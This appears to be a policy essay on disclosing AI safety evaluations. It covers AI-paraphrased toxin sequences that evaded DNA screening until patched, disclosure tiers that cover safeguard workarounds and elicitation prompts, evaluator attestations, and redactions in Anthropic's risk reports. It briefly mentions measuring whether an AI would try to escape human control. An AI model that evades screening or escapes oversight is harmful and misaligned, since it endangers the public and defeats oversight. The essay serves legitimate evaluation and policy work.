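The Paraphrase Project began with a weakness in the screening of DNA orders. Companies that make DNA to order check requests against sequences they should not supply, but their software was not necessarily designed to recognise altered versions of them. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft tested this with the biochemist David Baker while preparing for a workshop in October 2023. They used AI to generate altered versions of a known toxin's sequence and sent them to four companies for screening, and virtually all of the altered sequences passed.

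*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes computer-based tests of DNA screening that used thousands of synthetic variants of known toxins. The team kept the problem it found confidential for ten months while it worked with four DNA synthesis companies on patches, which greatly improved detection. Microsoft described this as a cybersecurity-style response, and it resembled the responsible disclosure of a software flaw.

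The collaborators disagreed about how much to disclose, even with a patch ready. The journal *Science* rejected the paper at first, then published it in October 2025 with part of the supporting material withheld. The nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) manages tiered access to that material. Researchers must explain who they are and why they want it, and the more sensitive parts require stricter checks.

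IBBIS can give details to some scientists and refuse them to others. Officials had no organisation that could do this during the influenza dispute. The public learns that the weakness existed and that updated software can catch most of what the earlier version missed. A company that wants to improve its screening can apply for the details. Everyone else has to trust the paper's account, or trust IBBIS to give access to people who might disagree with that account. Tessa Alexanian, one of the paper's authors, worked at IBBIS, so the organisation controlling access is not entirely independent of the research.

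The arrangement also leaves some risk. A company that hasn't installed the patch is still vulnerable, and an attacker can learn from the paper that such companies may be worth looking for. The patch can't cover every future design either. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre said predicting which dangerous proteins people might create remained a significant challenge.

The ten months of secrecy worked because a small group of companies controlled the software that needed changing and used the time to patch it. Publication was much less dangerous once they had a patch, so the secrecy could end. Disclosure tends to favour defenders under these conditions.

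Some AI evaluations meet the same conditions. If testers find that a chatbot gives dangerous laboratory advice, its developer can add filters or restrict that advice to approved users before the details are published. AI Frontiers estimated that building these safeguards can take months, since the developer must define what the model should refuse, create training examples, and test the filters across all its products. A week of testing shortly before release, like SecureBio's with GPT-5.5, may therefore find a problem too late for the developer to fix it before release.

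No such remedy exists for downloaded open-weight models, or for a laboratory technique, which works just as well after ten months of secrecy. An organisation like IBBIS could still control access to a test of such knowledge, but it would have no obvious date for relaxing the rules. It would need money, secure storage and trustworthy reviewers for as long as the answers remained both dangerous and hard to find elsewhere.

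## How can outsiders check a safety claim when details are withheld?

When a company announces that its new model can't help someone make a weapon, a careful reader wants to know what the company tested, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, and what result would have changed its conclusion. Some of those answers could be dangerous to publish, but companies have often left out the many harmless ones as well.

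Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, looked at how eight AI developers tested for biological risk. They found no information on whether four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) ran such tests at all. Anthropic had published the most, but even its report on Claude Opus 4 didn't state the range of possible scores in an uplift study, so Ho and Berg couldn't tell whether its risk threshold made sense. People using only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement, or 125%. No result could have reached that if scores stopped at 100%, though the threshold might make sense if they could go higher.

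Ho and Berg accepted that the grading rubric might be too sensitive to print. But knowing the highest possible score, or who tried to break the model's safeguards, would not help an attacker. They concluded that information hazards were unlikely to fully explain the missing details, and noted that a company has an incentive to under-report danger because finding it means extra safety work. In this case, however, Anthropic said it could not rule out the risk and tightened its protections, which Ho and Berg thought largely justified.

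### What three model reports left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded three model reports against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report complied fully or in part. No single report came close to that total. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any one test, and Google's at most 5 of 19.

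None of the reports met the other seven criteria. All three lacked a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would prove the company's conclusion wrong. Publishing a sample question or a prompting method could be hazardous, though a company can black out part of a question. A statement of what would prove the conclusion wrong seems much less useful to an attacker.

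Some of the missing information was already public. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts, so readers could see only that it had improved. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three. The comparison slightly favors Gemini because the experts took a harder version of the virology test.

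The version of a test can change what its results appear to show. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test when they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio later gave both models the form it recommends, which requires them to identify every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The single-answer form may have been too easy to separate them. OpenAI wasn't concealing anything, since it had said which form it used and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation. Still, someone who read only OpenAI's report would have thought that the new model was no better at virology than the old one.

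Evidence on 2026 reports comes from reviews of individual documents, and the most detailed reviews concern automated research, not biology. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. The published argument didn't support the conclusion, so an ordinary reader couldn't tell that the conclusion was right.

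### Deciding who sees what

Companies would have less room to omit harmless details if they agreed in advance which details were sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of advanced AI developers, attempted this for biology in March 2025. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into three tiers: public, shared among trusted networks, and private. Trusted networks can include government agencies, other developers and selected researchers. Private information goes only to those who need it to deal with the risk, such as the model's developer and sometimes a government agency.

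Suppose a company gives its model a private virology test with 200 questions. The tiers would divide its report roughly like this:

| Part of the invented report | Who sees it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored 38% and specialists scored 24% | Public | Readers can't interpret the model's score without the comparison |
| One sample question, with the virus's name removed | Public | It shows what kind of skill the test measures |
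| The test covers advice on laboratory work, not the work itself | Public | It stops readers from drawing too much from the score |
| The full scenario of misuse that the company fears | Trusted networks | Experts can criticise it, but it could give someone ideas |
| The prompts and tools that raised the score from 31% to 38% | Trusted networks | Other testers can repeat the result, but so could an attacker |
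| A way round the model's safeguards that testers found by accident | Private | It works until the company fixes it |
| The other 199 questions and all the answers | Private | They are hazardous, and a leak would spoil the test |

These are defaults, and a surprising result can move an item into a stricter tier. For example, the Forum would normally publish the model's name, but not if the test had shown that the model was easy to exploit. The Forum also allows restrictions to be loosened later, so a company could share a vulnerability more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

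The experts the Forum consulted disagreed most visibly about the fifth row. Many wanted companies to publish their elicitation methods, but there wasn't enough agreement to put these in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggested that a company could publish the number of hours it spent and its general approach, such as letting the model use tools.

That compromise matters most when a company claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous capability. The strength of such a claim depends on how thoroughly testers looked for the capability, and a low score may just mean that they gave up early. Some experts told the Forum that companies should disclose more when they claim inability than when they report danger. They reasoned that if the model can't do the harmful thing, there is less to hide, and outsiders need the details to check. Wrongly concluding that a model lacks the capability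 also leaves it without needed safeguards, whereas a false alarm leads to unnecessary ones.

There is less to hide only if the safety claim is true. If the testers missed something, a detailed account of their methods could save a more persistent attacker time, but it could also let an outside expert notice the mistake first. Publishing only the hours spent testing and the general approach would reveal a careless test, but probably not a careful one that used the wrong method.

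### Asking someone else to look

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) recommended that a company leave sensitive details out of its model report, show them to an independent party such as a government AI security institute, and include that party's statement, called an attestation, in the report. In the invented example, an institute might state that it had read the prompts, that they were as strong as any it knew of, and that 38% was a fair estimate of the model's ability. Without seeing the prompts, readers would learn that the company had tried hard enough. When Reed and colleagues graded the three reports, they counted a withheld detail as reported if a third party had attested to it.

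When an institute attests to a safety claim without releasing the evidence, readers have to judge the institute instead. They need to know whether it had enough time and access, and whether it could have published an unfavourable statement.

Outside testers often have little time and limited access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) noted in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two outside groups had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside testers can usually send a model questions and read its answers, but can't examine its internal workings or train it further. They may therefore miss a capability that a determined attacker with a stolen copy could bring out.

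An evaluator's freedom to publish an unfavourable statement depends on its agreement with the company. For the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its findings, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off. METR disclosed this arrangement, but readers of the final text can't know what the first draft contained.

METR had more independence in a pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave silently before approving the release of any of its information, so if another company had joined and dropped out after a bad result, the public might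 never have known. METR also acknowledged that it needs good relationships with the companies, and that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

SecureBio set stricter rules in its 2026 principles for assessing models. They build on AEF-1, a standard SecureBio helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations. SecureBio withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property. It decides what is hazardous by checking whether the material falls within an existing set of biological questions that AI models should refuse, by consulting people in universities, civil society and government, or both. A developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but may not remove results to hide performance or unfavourable findings. If SecureBio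 redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

Without the ban on hiding performance, a developer could withhold almost any bad score as confidential business information. SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement where disclosure is appropriate, so readers don't depend on the developer's summary. It discloses its funding and which versions of the model it could test, and says publicly if it thinks its access was inadequate.

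The AEF-1 standard leaves a lot to judgement. Charnock and colleagues describe it as setting "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access" to whatever is being tested. The standard does not specify which kinds of access are sufficient for which claims, so a tester and a developer could both say in good faith that they had followed it after very different evaluations.

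### When most of the evidence is missing

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research speed is a hard test of this remedy because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Anthropic said it was concerned about competition, but readers would be in much the same position if the hidden evidence were about virology.

METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the METR team wasn't unanimous, and said that a rate of 1.3 or three times the earlier one would not have surprised it. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a figure of 1.9, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about task difficulty. METR also relied on evidence it could not publish. It worked from records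 and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR used that right and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they protected.

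A reader can reasonably conclude that METR, a qualified outside group, examined a large amount of internal data and found that research had sped up a lot. Anthropic broadly agreed, which is some evidence that METR had not misread the data, although a company may have little reason to dispute a finding that it is making fast progress.

The size of the speed-up and its causes are much harder to check. METR estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026, but Brinsa reports that this was a subjective estimate and that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't see which obstacles METR considered or why it dismissed them.

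An attestation is most convincing when the hidden matter is a plain fact, such as whether a test had 200 questions or whether a company ran it on the final version of the model, because any two competent people who checked would give the same answer. Much of what Anthropic redacted was less clear-cut. METR wrote that this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different figure. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

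METR's access revealed details missing from the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa reports, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

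In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety and presented deep access for evaluators as its answer. It had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, with METR publishing the results.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, was more doubtful about relying on evaluators. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argued that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because the companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Accountants can check a company's books without publishing them because they already agree on how to keep books. AI evaluators are still working out their methods, and other researchers can't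 correct or improve a method if they never see how it performed. Her objection carries less weight for a multiple-choice virology test, which has a clear scoring rule, than for a broad judgement about how much AI is speeding up research.

### What officials can ask for

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) gave the same competitive reason as for the redactions, but accepted that withholding the information "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

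Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason for keeping information from competitors doesn't justify keeping it from a committee that would not publish it. The Frontier Model Forum's middle tier is based on the same distinction. Anthropic could answer that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, but White's letter didn't include that argument.

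Charnock and colleagues list several ways other industries reduce the risk of a leak, including rooms where reviewers read documents on site, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and logs of who opened which file. A committee could read a report under those conditions without keeping a copy.

European officials may not have to rely on a company's goodwill. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues complain that it doesn't specify what this means, and propose three levels, from questioning the model to examining its internal workings with comprehensive information about how the company built it. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission its own powers of access, but mentions only access through a programming interface and "further appropriate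 technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed draft rules that would spell this out. Officials could examine the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), inspect the systems it runs on, and use any level of access that the company gives its own employees. That last provision would let the Commission demand roughly what Anthropic has given METR voluntarily.
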